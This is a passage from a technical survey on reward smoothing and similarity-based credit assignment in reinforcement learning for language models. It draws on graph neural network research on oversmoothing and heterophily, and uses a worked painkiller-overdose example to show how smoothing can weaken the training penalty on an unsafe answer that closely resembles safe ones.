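Suppose three nodes stand in a row with the values 0, 0 and 9, and each takes the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. After one round the values are 0, 3 and 4.5. After two rounds they are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.75, and after three they are about 2, 2.6 and 3.1. With enough rounds, all three values approach 2.57 and no longer show which node started at 9, an effect called oversmoothing.

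Dirichlet energy measures how much difference remains between neighbours. For each connected pair, we square the difference between the two values, multiply it by the edge weight if the graph has weights, and add up the results. In the row of three nodes, the energy falls from 81 to 11.25, then to 2.6 and 0.6. When each node has a list of features, we use the squared distance between the lists instead.

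For rewards, this is the same sum that GraphAE multiplies by λ in its objective.

Some smoothing can be useful. *Position* (Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Li, Han and Wu that applied repeated averaging to a small social network. The averaging first separated the classes better and only later made all the nodes alike. Noise within each class shrinks first, which is also what reward smoothing is meant to achieve. But this helps only if the nodes that merge early belong to the same class, and a cluster of near-duplicate answers can contain both safe and unsafe ones.

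### The dispute over deep networks

Graph neural networks often get worse as they get deeper. Kormann and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), the most common design, on Cora. It predicted 77.1 per cent of the papers' subjects correctly with two layers, 36.0 per cent with eight and 31.9 per cent with sixteen. The standard explanation is oversmoothing, where each extra layer averages neighbouring nodes again and makes them harder to tell apart.

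Park and colleagues dispute this. They built 128-layer networks and removed one step at a time to find which one made the features alike. The features became alike about as fast without any averaging as in the complete networks, and much more slowly with averaging alone. They were mostly shrinking to zero. This also happens in ordinary deep networks, where it leads to vanishing gradients, meaning the training signal fades before it reaches the early layers. With two standard remedies, skip connections and batch normalisation, Park and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers without the usual loss of accuracy.

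Park and colleagues measured collapse in untrained networks, because a plain 128-layer network can't be trained. Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, object to this common practice because small starting weights can cause the decay on their own. That objection fits Park and colleagues' view that averaging isn't the main cause, and the decay did slow considerably when they used larger starting weights. But it also means that the measurements provide little evidence about trained networks.

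Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More*, dispute the standard account with counterexamples. In one network design, Dirichlet energy rose with depth instead of falling. In several others, doubling the weights reversed the trend, although multiplying all the features by a constant doesn't affect how easily the classes can be separated. They also point out that if each class collapses to its own point, a classifier can still separate the classes perfectly.

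Kormann and colleagues tested whether preventing oversmoothing improves accuracy. They trained the plain GCN and three designs meant to resist oversmoothing on seven graphs, with 2 to 64 layers. The resistant designs mostly kept the features distinct, but the best results still usually came from shallow networks. One resistant design, GCNII, scored 76.3 per cent on Cora with both 2 and 64 layers. The researchers suspect that distant nodes hold little relevant information, so that adding layers to reach them doesn't improve accuracy.

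Zhang and colleagues defend the idea of oversmoothing but criticise its usual measure, Dirichlet energy. They found that accuracy often drops well before Dirichlet energy does. The drop in accuracy coincides much more closely with a fall in the features' effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the nodes still differ.

These papers disagree about why deep networks fail. None of them denies that plain averaging, repeated often enough, makes connected nodes alike.

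### What carries over to a single smoothing step

Most of the dispute concerns things GraphAE doesn't have, such as learned weights between rounds of averaging and gradients that must pass through many layers. GraphAE smooths a group's rewards once. Repeated averaging would reach the same solution only if each round mixed the original rewards back in, which keeps the rewards from becoming completely equal at any finite λ. GCNII similarly adds each node's initial features at every layer. Oversmoothing through depth is therefore a loose analogy for what GraphAE does to an unsafe answer.

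The criticism of Dirichlet energy applies better here. We calculated the energy for two groups from the earlier painkiller example, with λ = 1 and the median bandwidth. In the group of seven safe answers and one overdose answer, smoothing lowers the energy of the rewards by 97 per cent, but standardisation restores the whole penalty. In the group of six near-duplicates and two weak replies, smoothing lowers the energy by 95 per cent, and the penalty almost vanishes. So the energy falls slightly more in the group where the penalty survives.

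Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica compare Dirichlet energy with a version that divides it by the overall size of the features. Calculating the energy from the standardised advantages instead of the rewards corrects for size in a similar way. The energy then stays the same in the first group and falls by about 90 per cent in the second. Anyone who monitors reward smoothing with an energy measure should therefore apply it after standardisation. The effective rank that Zhang and colleagues recommend does not help here, because a single list of rewards has only one direction even before smoothing.

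### A small labelled graph

Oversmoothing concerns how much a method averages, which is separate from whether the averaged nodes belong together. That depends on the graph's labels. In a homophilous graph, connected nodes mostly share a label, as when papers cite others on the same subject. In a heterophilous graph, connected nodes often have different labels, as when fraudsters in a transaction network tend to connect to accomplices more than to other fraudsters.

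For example, in the group of six near-duplicates and two weak replies, we can label the overdose answer unsafe and the other seven safe, since the weak replies are harmless. If we draw lines only between answers that closely resemble each other, we get 15 lines among the six near-duplicates and one between the weak replies.

The edge-homophily ratio is

number of lines between nodes with the same label / number of all lines

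Five of the 16 lines connect the overdose answer to a safe one, so the ratio is 11/16, or about 0.69. The graph is mostly homophilous by this measure.

For a single node, the same ratio is the share of its neighbours that have its label. It is 0.8 for each of the five safe near-duplicates, 1 for each weak reply and 0 for the overdose answer, which matters most for safety.

Luan, Hua and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* that the edge ratio can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. They list an adjusted ratio that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how many edges each label's nodes have. For this small graph, the adjusted ratio is −0.19, so connected answers share a label less often than expected by chance.

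### Why one round can be enough

Yan, Hashemi and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, worked out what a single round of averaging does to a node with unlike neighbours. Suppose a graph has two equally common classes, with average features of +1 and −1, and all nodes have the same number of neighbours, d. If a share h of a node's neighbours belongs to its own class, one round of averaging multiplies its expected feature by

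(1 + (2h − 1)d) / (d + 1)

A node with five neighbours keeps its full value if all five share its class, and two thirds of it if four do. If none do, its value is multiplied by −2/3, which puts the node on the other class's side.

If the six near-duplicates were nodes in such a network, each would be connected to all the others. With the safe answers starting at +1 and the overdose answer at −1, just one round would set all six to their average, +0.67, making the overdose answer indistinguishable from the safe ones.

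GraphAE changes scores less than this because it gives each answer's own score the largest weight. By the gap rule, about a fifth of the reward gap remains in this group. But the error has the same direction and the same cause. The unsafe answer has no unsafe neighbours, so averaging moves its score towards those of the safe answers.

Yan and colleagues compared their theory with real graphs. In the 183-node Texas graph, 87 per cent of nodes had so many unlike neighbours that averaging should move them towards another class. A GCN classified 55.1 per cent of test nodes correctly, compared with 80.8 per cent for an ordinary network that used only each node's own features. In the Cora graph, only 6.5 per cent of nodes had that many unlike neighbours, and the GCN classified 87.0 per cent of test nodes correctly, compared with 75.7 per cent for the ordinary network.

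Their remedy is to give some connections a negative sign, so that an unlike neighbour pushes a node away instead of pulling it closer. If a share e of the signs is wrong, the factor becomes

(1 + (1 − 2e)d) / (d + 1)

The result no longer depends on h, the share of like neighbours. With five neighbours, the node keeps its full value if no signs are wrong, two thirds if a fifth are wrong, and a sixth if half are wrong.

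Yan and colleagues' complete model scored 84.9 per cent on Texas and 86.9 per cent on Wisconsin, a similar graph on which the GCN scored 51.8 per cent. Those are large gains over the GCN, but the network that ignored the graph scored 80.8 and 85.3 per cent. The complete model therefore mostly undid the harm of averaging and added little beyond that. It combined signed edges with two other changes, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the signs.

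The model estimates edge signs from the cosine similarity between features, which would give a near-duplicate pair a positive sign. Signed edges could therefore fix a reward graph only if the signs came from another source.

### When unlike neighbours do no harm

Heterophily isn't always a problem. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a graph in which every node of class 0 is blue, every node of class 1 is red, and each node is connected only to the other class. When each node takes its neighbours' average colour, the two classes swap colours. They are as easy to separate as before, and a classifier only has to learn that red now means class 0. Yan and colleagues credit *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) with an early version of this finding.

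Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica give a more extreme example, in which all nodes start with identical features and every connection joins nodes of different classes. One layer that sums the neighbours' features still classifies every node correctly, because nodes in one class have more neighbours than nodes in the other.

Luan and colleagues tested how often this happens in practice. On 27 graphs, they compared networks that average over neighbours with otherwise identical networks that don't. The table shows some results for the simplest pair, which differ only in one round of averaging.

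| Graph | Edge-homophily ratio | Accuracy without averaging (%) | Accuracy with one round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.05 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| Flickr | 0.24 | 89.9 | 60.1 |
| BlogCatalog | 0.40 | 91.9 | 71.1 |
| Chameleon, filtered | 0.24 | 35.7 | 44.0 |
| Wiki-cooc | 0.34 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Cora | 0.81 | 74.3 | 85.1 |

Both Flickr and Wiki-cooc are heterophilous, but a single round of averaging lowered performance by about 30 percentage points on Flickr and raised it by about 24 on Wiki-cooc. BlogCatalog has a higher edge-homophily ratio than Wiki-cooc, yet averaging made predictions on it much worse, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to whether averaging will help. Luan and colleagues classify ten of the 21 heterophilous graphs as malignant, meaning that averaging consistently made predictions worse, and six as benign. On the other five, the result depended on the type of network.

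Some of the evidence that averaging unlike neighbours is harmless has weakened. On Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages, Yan and colleagues' GCN scored 53.4 per cent, while the network without averaging scored 28.8. But the original Squirrel data leaked information from the training set into the test set. On a filtered version, Luan and colleagues' GCN scored 37.3 per cent and its counterpart without averaging scored 38.3. On Chameleon, a related graph, averaging still helped after filtering, but by less.

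The harmless cases also depend on nodes with the same label having similar mixtures of neighbours. *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows how fragile this pattern can be. Removing one of a node's three neighbours leaves the mixture unchanged if all three share the node's class, but changes it from a third each to half and half if they come from three different classes. A group of eight sampled answers is small enough that adding or removing one can change an unsafe answer's neighbourhood considerably.

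A graph like GraphAE's can't produce the colour-swapping pattern, which would need every safe answer to be close to the unsafe ones but far from the other safe ones. Its edge weights come from distances, and two answers that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. If two safe answers each have a weight of 0.9 to the same overdose answer, the weight between them is at least 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

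### Minorities inside a homophilous graph

Most groups of answers probably have a high homophily ratio, because unsafe near-duplicates are rare. Suppose that one of 100 groups looks like the small labelled graph above, and the other 99 have the same lines but contain only safe answers. Five of the 1,600 lines then connect unlike answers, so the overall ratio is 0.997. Someone who checked only this ratio would conclude that averaging was safe.

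Mao and colleagues examined this kind of hidden minority by sorting the test nodes of several graphs by the share of neighbours with the same label and measuring accuracy separately for each range. On two homophilous graphs, PubMed and Ogbn-arxiv, a GCN was more accurate overall than networks that ignore connections, but less accurate on nodes where at most 40 per cent of the neighbours shared the label. One of the networks that ignore connections was trained to imitate a graph network's predictions and was about as accurate overall, so poor training doesn't explain the difference.

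The reverse happened on two heterophilous graphs, where the GCN tended to do worse on the minority of nodes that were homophilous. This is partly because a classifier learns mainly from the most common pattern and then applies that pattern to nodes that don't follow it.

A graph's edge-homophily ratio can be very misleading. Luan and colleagues report a ratio of 0.62 for genius, a graph with 421,961 nodes, but the average ratio per node is only 0.10. Nodes with many connections dominate the first figure, while the second counts every node equally. Averaging over neighbours hurt performance on this graph, where the GCN scored 83.3 per cent and its counterpart without averaging scored 86.6.

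GraphAE's average benchmark gains could hide the same split. To check, one would need to report the change in advantages separately for answers whose nearest neighbours have a different safety label.

One measure in Luan and colleagues' survey uses the average cosine similarity between connected nodes' features instead of label agreement. A safe answer and its unsafe near-duplicate would score close to 1 on that measure even though their labels differ, so feature similarity can't substitute for the labels.

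### Averaging labels instead of features

The two settings differ most in what they average. A graph neural network averages features, which are its evidence about a node, and then learns to turn them into a label. Reward smoothing averages the scores themselves, which correspond to the labels. The consequences below are inferences from how the methods work, since none of these experiments smoothed rewards.

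A network can learn to compensate for averaging. When Park and colleagues gave every node in a graph the same features, a trained GCN still reached at least 91.3 per cent of its normal accuracy on all five graphs they tested, because its averaging step gives different results for nodes with different numbers of connections. Learned weights can also enlarge small differences that matter and ignore large, irrelevant ones.

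GRPO's only comparable step is standardisation, which scales all reward differences within a group by the same factor. It therefore can't enlarge the gap between a right and a wrong dose relative to the gap between a clear and a rambling reply. It also can't correct for a reversal in which good answers get low rewards. If smoothing swapped the rewards of safe and unsafe answers, as in the graph of red and blue nodes, training would encourage the unsafe ones.

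Mistakes are also easier to notice in Cora than in GraphAE. When averaging blurs the features of a Cora paper, its true subject stays the same, so the error lowers accuracy and training can partly correct it. In GraphAE, the smoothed rewards determine what the language model learns, and no later step compares them with a true label. Rising smoothed rewards during training would therefore not reveal that the penalty for a wrong dose had disappeared.

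## Other ways of sharing credit by similarity

GraphAE averages rewards over similar answers, but other recent methods use similarity differently. Some compute the reward from it, or use it to estimate rewards for unlabelled answers. Others use it to choose what to compare a result with, or to decide that two steps are the same. These methods treat a near-duplicate pair very differently. The scores in the worked examples are again invented, and no published test of these methods appears to include unsafe near-duplicates.

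### Similarity as the reward

For maths problems, a model can train without labels by majority voting: it answers many times, and training treats the most frequent result as correct. Two translations or summaries are rarely identical, so Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, replaced exact matches with similarity. Their method works like this:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a prompt.
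2. An encoder turns each answer into an embedding. A clustering algorithm then groups the answers, and the method keeps only the largest cluster.
3. Each remaining answer's score is its average cosine similarity to the others.
4. The highest and lowest scorers form a training pair. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs, trains the model to favour the higher scorer.

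None of these steps checks whether an answer is right. Suppose the largest cluster contains five safe near-duplicates, the overdose answer and two safe reworded answers. The safe near-duplicates have a similarity of 0.98 to one another, the overdose answer has 0.96 to each of them, and the reworded answers have 0.80 to everything else. The scores are then 0.926 for each safe near-duplicate, 0.914 for the overdose answer and 0.80 for each reworded answer. DPO trains the model to favour a safe near-duplicate over a safe reworded answer, and does not penalise the overdose answer.

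The overdose answer can even score highest. Real near-duplicates usually differ in a few harmless words too, which might lower the safe answers' similarity to one another to 0.95. If the overdose answer has the most typical wording, its similarity to each of them could still be 0.96. It would then score 0.914 and the safe answers 0.909, so DPO would train the model to favour the overdose.

Voting works better if the cluster contains only the six near-duplicates. With the original similarities, the overdose answer has the lowest score, 0.960 against 0.976, so it correctly becomes the dispreferred answer. But if most of the near-duplicates contained the extra zero, the same rule would favour the overdose. Discarding the smaller clusters doesn't help, because this removes answers that look unusual, and the overdose answer looks much like the others.

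Jiang and colleagues chose DPO partly because it tolerates mislabelled pairs. This tolerance helps most with random errors, which tend to cancel out over many pairs. An encoder that is barely sensitive to numbers would make the same kind of error every time, so its errors would be less likely to cancel out.

In tests on six models, Jiang and colleagues' semantic voting usually improved translations and summaries. It was also more stable than having the model judge its own answers. For example, on news summaries by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, self-judging cut a quality score from 45.5 to 1.7, while semantic voting left it at 45.5. On summaries of medical abstracts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, semantic voting raised ROUGE-L from 18.8 to 29.6. ROUGE-L measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a single wrong dose would barely lower it.

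### Agreement with a correctness check

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, also reward answers for resembling one another, but as a safeguard they give this reward only to answers that reach the correct result. Their method, RoAR, is for maths problems with known solutions. It compares the reasoning in each answer with the reasoning in every other answer in the group, including the wrong ones. It averages the cosine similarity of the embeddings and the overlap in words, then adds this agreement score to the usual GRPO reward.

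This safeguard widens the gap between two nearly identical answers when only one is correct. If a correct result earns 1 and both answers have an agreement score of 0.9, the correct answer gets 1.9 and the wrong one gets 0. Without the safeguard, the wrong answer would get 0.9, which is more than a wrong answer with unusual wording would get.

In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving the bonus to all answers lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks from 55.5 to 51.9 per cent. But each of these scores comes from a single training run. Over three runs, RoAR averaged 53.4 per cent and GRPO 51.6, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

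The safeguard checks only the final result, and a correct result can follow from faulty reasoning. Son and colleagues examined 126 pairs of correct answers from a model trained with plain GRPO. Each pair contained the highest-agreement and lowest-agreement answers to one problem. Annotators, who didn't know which was which, found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 35 per cent of the low-agreement answers and 22 per cent of the high-agreement ones. Agreement is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of sound reasoning.

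Training with RoAR seemed to improve the reasoning. On 100 problems that four trained models all solved, 18 per cent of the RoAR model's answers had such flaws, compared with 32 per cent of the GRPO model's. Similarity can therefore help to expose errors when an independent check comes first. For the painkiller question, a reward model or a fact-checker would have to provide that check, and any overdose answer it missed would also receive the bonus.

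### Rewards for unlabelled answers

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) deals with missing rewards instead of noisy ones. In the main experiments, only 20 per cent of the answers have a true reward, and a graph neural network predicts the rewards for the rest. The graph contains questions and the model's reasoning and final answers. Each question connects to the questions most similar to it, while the reasoning and answer from each attempt connect only to each other and to their own question.

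Both answers in a near-duplicate pair respond to the same question, so they have the same links to other questions. The network separates them by their text, since it also uses the embeddings of each answer and its reasoning. Unlike GraphAE's formula, the network's learned weights can enlarge a small difference that matters.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, MemReward then turns each prediction into a reward of 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This can widen a small gap between predictions or erase a large one. For example, predictions of 0.52 for the safe answer and 0.48 for the overdose answer become 1 and 0, but predictions of 0.95 and 0.55 both become 1.

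On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, MemReward averaged 77.02 over ten benchmarks, or 97.3 per cent of the 79.12 from training with all the true rewards. Training on the labelled fifth alone averaged 75.67, or 95.6 per cent, so MemReward closed about two fifths of the gap between partial and full labels. The gain was larger on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where MemReward raised the average from 62.72 to 68.10, compared with 70.47 for full labels.

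Luo and colleagues compared MemReward with two simpler methods that rely on similarity between questions. One takes a majority vote among the nearest labelled questions, and the other, label propagation, spreads labels over the graph with fixed weights. Both averaged 75.97 on the 3-billion-parameter model, only 0.30 above training on the labelled answers alone.

A likely reason is that similarity between questions gives no information about which of two answers to the same question is better. If every answer in a group gets the same predicted reward, that reward doesn't distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, however differently they are worded.

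MemReward's own predictions were also imperfect, with between 74.9 and 77.3 per cent correct during training of the 3-billion-parameter model. But such errors had little effect on benchmark scores. When Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with a probability of one half, which made the predictions random, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average fell by only 1.01 points. Most of its 5.38-point gain apparently didn't depend on accurate predictions. A few misjudged near-duplicates would not show up in an average like this.

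### Subtracting instead of averaging

Some methods for training agents, which act in many steps, use similarity to decide which actions can be compared fairly. An agent may fail at a task because of one bad step among twenty good ones, but GRPO gives every step the same advantage. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which compares individual steps without extra attempts. Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. GiGPO groups the different actions the agent took from that state and compares what followed.

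An action's return is the total reward that comes after it, with later rewards counting slightly less. GiGPO takes each action's return, subtracts the average return of all the actions taken from the same state, optionally divides by the standard deviation of those returns, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt.

Two states match only if they are identical, so one changed digit or an added "not" prevents a match. However, many steps then have nothing to be compared with and get only the ordinary GRPO advantage. These steps made up less than 35 per cent of the total in Feng and colleagues' measurements.

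Exact matching also depends on the text that describes the state. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents carry out text commands. An agent has to check separately what it is carrying unless the developer adds this to each observation. A method that matched raw observations alone could therefore treat an agent holding a knife and one holding a mug as being in the same state.

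Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, replaced GiGPO's exact matches with a similarity-weighted baseline. In their method, ProxMO, the baseline for a step is

B = Σⱼ wⱼ Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the return at the same step of attempt j. The weight wⱼ is proportional to exp(sⱼ / 0.1), where sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the two states, and the weights add up to 1. The step's advantage is its own return minus B. A state with a similarity of 0.99 gets about 90 per cent of the weight of an identical one, while a state with a similarity of 0.5 gets less than 1 per cent.

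Subtracting the returns of similar cases has a very different effect from averaging them. Suppose an agent takes two actions from the same state, with returns of 1.0 and 0.8, and the whole group's average return is 0.5. The other states are too different to matter. The table gives the advantages without standardisation, with λ = 1 for the averaging.

| Method | Better action | Worse action | Gap |
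|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's average | +0.50 | +0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average the pair's returns as GraphAE would, then subtract the group's average | +0.43 | +0.37 | 0.07 |
| Subtract the pair's own average | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

Averaging removes two thirds of the gap between the two actions and encourages both about equally. Subtracting the pair's average keeps the whole gap and removes the credit both actions share for starting from a promising state. Training then discourages the worse action, which plain GRPO would have encouraged.

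But subtraction doesn't protect against noise. If both actions deserved 0.9 and the difference came from an unreliable score, training would push two equally good actions in opposite directions. Averaging would have removed most of that error.

ProxMO also compares states rather than the actions taken from them. When all the answers in a group respond to a single prompt, they start from the same state, so their weights are equal and the baseline is the group's average. The safe answer and the overdose answer therefore keep their full reward gap, however similar their embeddings are.

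The danger arises when two states look alike but require different actions. Suppose a model questions a simulated patient before giving advice about a painkiller. In one attempt, the patient reports "no liver disease", and the model earns a return of 1 for recommending the usual dose. In another, the patient reports "liver disease", and the model rightly says to ask a doctor first. This answer earns only 0.4 because it is less informative, but recommending the usual dose would have earned 0.

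If the two states have almost equal weights, the baseline for both is about 0.7, and the cautious advice gets an advantage of −0.3. A fair comparison would be with the other action available for the same patient. The baseline would be the average of 0.4 and 0, and the advantage would be +0.2. Training discourages the right advice because one word is missing from an otherwise identical conversation.

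ProxMO's similarity measure is especially likely to miss that word. It uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs and gives less weight to words that are common across texts, such as "no". TF-IDF also ignores word order, so swapping the positions of a mug and an apple in a description doesn't change its representation. A rare number would affect the similarity more, since TF-IDF treats 400 and 4,000 as unrelated words.

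An unusual state causes a milder problem, because a step's own return counts in its baseline. If the other seven states in a group of eight each have a similarity of 0.5 to the unusual one, the step's own return makes up 95 per cent of the baseline. Its step-level advantage is then less than 5 per cent of the difference between its return and the average of the others. Fang and colleagues introduced soft weights because a third of GiGPO's steps had no match, but a state unlike any other still gets very little signal from ProxMO.

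### Merging lines of reasoning

*GraphPO* (2026) applies a similarity threshold to reasoning. A model works on a problem in steps of 512 to 2,048 tokens and branches into several continuations after each step. It also summarises its reasoning so far, and an encoder embeds the summary. If the summaries on two branches have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, GraphPO treats the branches as being in the same state and pools the evidence about how promising that state is.

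A state's score starts as the share of its continuations that end in a correct answer. After a merge, the score becomes

S = (c + 0.7c′) / (t + 0.7t′)

where c is the number of correct endings from the state itself and t is the number of all its endings. The symbols c′ and t′ stand for the same counts from the states merged with it.

Suppose the problem is to calculate a dose. One branch has the right intermediate figure, and all four of its continuations succeed. Another has an extra zero in that figure, and all four of its continuations fail. Scored separately, the two states get 1 and 0. After a merge they get 0.59 and 0.41, so 18 per cent of the gap remains. For an isolated pair in GraphAE at λ = 1, a third remains. If five correct states merge with the wrong one, the correct states get 0.84 and the wrong one gets 0.78, which leaves 7 per cent of the gap.

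GraphPO then calculates each step's reward from the change in score and standardises it among competing steps. Whether this restores the penalty depends on the other steps, as in the earlier groups of answers. The merge also halves the number of new continuations from a branch that reaches a known state, so there are fewer chances to discover that the branch with the extra zero fails.

The summaries could help or hurt. A short summary that keeps the wrong figure dilutes it less than the full reasoning would, but one that omits the figure removes the only difference between the branches. Even keeping the detail may not be enough to distinguish them. The reversed drug-trial instruction in Frias's audit would have passed GraphPO's similarity threshold, although the audit used a different encoder.

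*GraphPO* includes a proof that wrong merges do limited damage. The proof assumes that merged states have nearly the same chance of leading to a correct answer, and that any difference shrinks as the threshold approaches 1. The dose example violates this assumption, because the two states have almost the same summary but only one is likely to lead to a correct answer.

The paper also argues that wrong merges partly correct themselves. GraphPO multiplies each step's reward by 1 minus the similarity between the states before and after that step, and the paper claims that a wrong merge shrinks this factor. This seems mistaken. The factor compares successive states on one branch, whereas GraphPO merges only states that don't lead to each other, so a wrong merge would not change the factor.

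For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, GraphPO averaged 40.9 per cent over five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 37.7 for the best method that branches without merging and 32.3 for GRPO. Accuracy was highest with a threshold near 0.92 and fell when the threshold was higher or lower. That threshold gave the best trade-off between missed and wrong merges, but the paper doesn't measure how many of the merges at 0.92 were wrong.

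### Credit for steps in failed attempts

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, address a concern almost opposite to the one about small edits. Two nearly identical steps can get opposite training signals because one attempt later succeeded and the other failed. They regard this as an inconsistency, and their method, SCPO, restores some credit to the step in the failed attempt.

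SCPO takes the longest successful attempt in a group as a reference. A model called a cross-encoder reads a step from a failed attempt together with a step from the reference and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A step qualifies for a bonus if this score, s, reaches 0.6 and the match lies further along the reference than any earlier match. The second condition stops an agent from collecting credit for the same progress twice. In ALFWorld, the bonus is

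0.5 × (s − 0.4) / 0.6

SCPO adds this to the step's return in GiGPO and leaves the penalty for the failed attempt as a whole unchanged.

For a medical agent, the step in the successful attempt might be stating the right dose, and the step in the failed attempt might be stating the dose with an extra zero. If the cross-encoder scored their similarity at 0.95, SCPO would give the wrong step a bonus of 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5, even though that step caused the failure. With initial returns of 1 and 0, the gap between the steps would shrink to 0.54 before standardisation.

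SCPO, ProxMO and GiGPO all improved on GRPO in ALFWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed, with each method's score next to the GRPO and GiGPO scores from the same paper. The SCPO and ProxMO papers used different test tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Method and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | The method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 72.8 | – | 86.7 |
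| GiGPO, 7 billion | 77.6 | – | 90.8 |
| ProxMO, 1.5 billion | 70.3 | 85.2 | 90.6 |
| ProxMO, 7 billion | 79.8 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
| SCPO, 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 86.7 | 93.7 |
| SCPO, 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.8 | 95.3 |

Kim and colleagues found that high scores in ALFWorld depend heavily on giving the agent a list of every possible action at each step. Success there may therefore be weak evidence of success in open-ended advice, where a model can write any dose.

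Xu and colleagues did examine which steps received credit in a sample of 2,555 steps from early in training. Of the credited steps, 74 per cent were exact copies of a step in a successful attempt, including the environment's response, so a wrong dose could only be among the other 26 per cent. They measured how close those remaining steps were to successful ones in an encoder's embeddings, which doesn't show whether a small difference made any of them harmful. They acknowledge that a matched step may be "irrelevant or harmful in context".

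They also tried SCPO on maths and code and saw no clear improvement. They say this is because the cross-encoder can't reliably tell a correct step in a derivation from a subtly incorrect one. In a household simulation, a failed step usually differs visibly from a successful one, such as being in the wrong room, but in a derivation, as in medical advice, the only difference may be one digit. These experiments were preliminary and found a lack of benefit, not measured harm, but they come closer than any other result here to showing that similarity-based credit fails on small edits.

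## From the altered advantage to what the model learns

Each answer gets a single advantage, but a language model writes one token at a time, and training changes its choice at each token. *DRACO* (2026) explains that GRPO multiplies the changes at all of an answer's tokens by that advantage. The two answers in a near-duplicate pair share most of their tokens, so their advantages mostly affect the same choices.

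The pushes and probabilities for the painkiller groups below are calculated, not measured. They use the unrounded advantages already worked out for those groups, with λ = 1, and leave out GRPO's clipping and KL penalty.

### The shared wording and the edited token

If the six near-duplicates in the group of five safe answers, one overdose answer and two weak replies are identical up to the extra zero, then at every position before it the model chose the same token after the same text six times. The six updates to each choice add up, so their total depends on the sum of the six advantages, which is +2.24 without smoothing and +3.36 with it. Smoothing therefore makes training reinforce the shared wording 50% more strongly.

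Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved the general rule in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. GRPO acts as if an opening shared by several answers had its own reward, equal to the average of those answers' rewards, and it counts the resulting advantage once for each answer. The proof assumes that every token has equal weight and that the model makes one update per batch of answers. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, at least two answers had the same opening in 99.8 per cent of 6,700 groups of six, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. Even a one-token opening would count, but the shared part of the answers grew during training.

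At the extra zero, the answers diverge. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Let p be the probability of the unsafe token at this point. An answer that contains the unsafe token pushes its logit by A(1 − p), where A is that answer's advantage. An answer that contains the safe token pushes the unsafe token's logit by −Ap, because making one token more likely makes the others less likely. For one overdose answer and five safe ones, the total is

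push = A_unsafe (1 − p) − 5 A_safe p

If the unsafe token has a probability of 1/6, matching its share of the six answers, this becomes

push = (5/6)(A_unsafe − A_safe)

So the choice at the edited token depends on the difference between the two advantages, and any credit that both answers receive cancels out. Smoothing weakens the push from −1.97 to −0.63, which leaves about a third of it, although only a twentieth of the overdose answer's negative advantage remains. The push also keeps its direction because, by the gap rule, smoothing can shrink the difference between two near-duplicates but can't reverse it.

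The table gives both effects for the three painkiller groups. In the groups with four near-duplicates, p is 1/4.

| Group and bandwidth | Push on the unsafe token | Push on the shared wording |
|---|---|---|
| Six near-duplicates, two weak; median | −1.97 → −0.63 | +2.24 → +3.36 |
| Four near-duplicates, four weak; median | −1.82 → −1.62 | +2.67 → +3.01 |
| Four near-duplicates, four weak; narrower | −1.82 → −0.85 | +2.67 → +3.75 |

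In the last group, smoothing gives the overdose answer a positive advantage, but the push on the unsafe token is still negative because the safe answers' advantage is much larger.

That protection is weaker for rare mistakes. If the unsafe token in the last group had a probability below about 2.3 per cent and appeared by chance, that group would push the token up. Groups without the mistake would push it down slightly, so the average push over many groups would probably still be downward.

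### Better wording can carry the wrong dose with it

The probability that the model gives an overdose is the probability that it uses the shared wording multiplied by the probability that it adds the extra zero when using that wording. With smoothing, training raises the probability of the shared wording more strongly and lowers the probability of the extra zero less strongly.

We can see which effect is larger with a simple model that makes only two choices. It first chooses either the shared wording, with a probability of 75 per cent, or a rambling reply, with a probability of 25 per cent, as in the group of eight. If it chooses the shared wording, it adds the extra zero one time in six. Each choice has its own logits, and one update changes each logit by 0.05 times the push on it.

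| Probability (%) | Before the update | After plain GRPO | After GRPO with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | 75.0 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Extra zero within that wording | 16.7 | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| Overdose answer overall | 12.5 | 11.1 | 12.8 |

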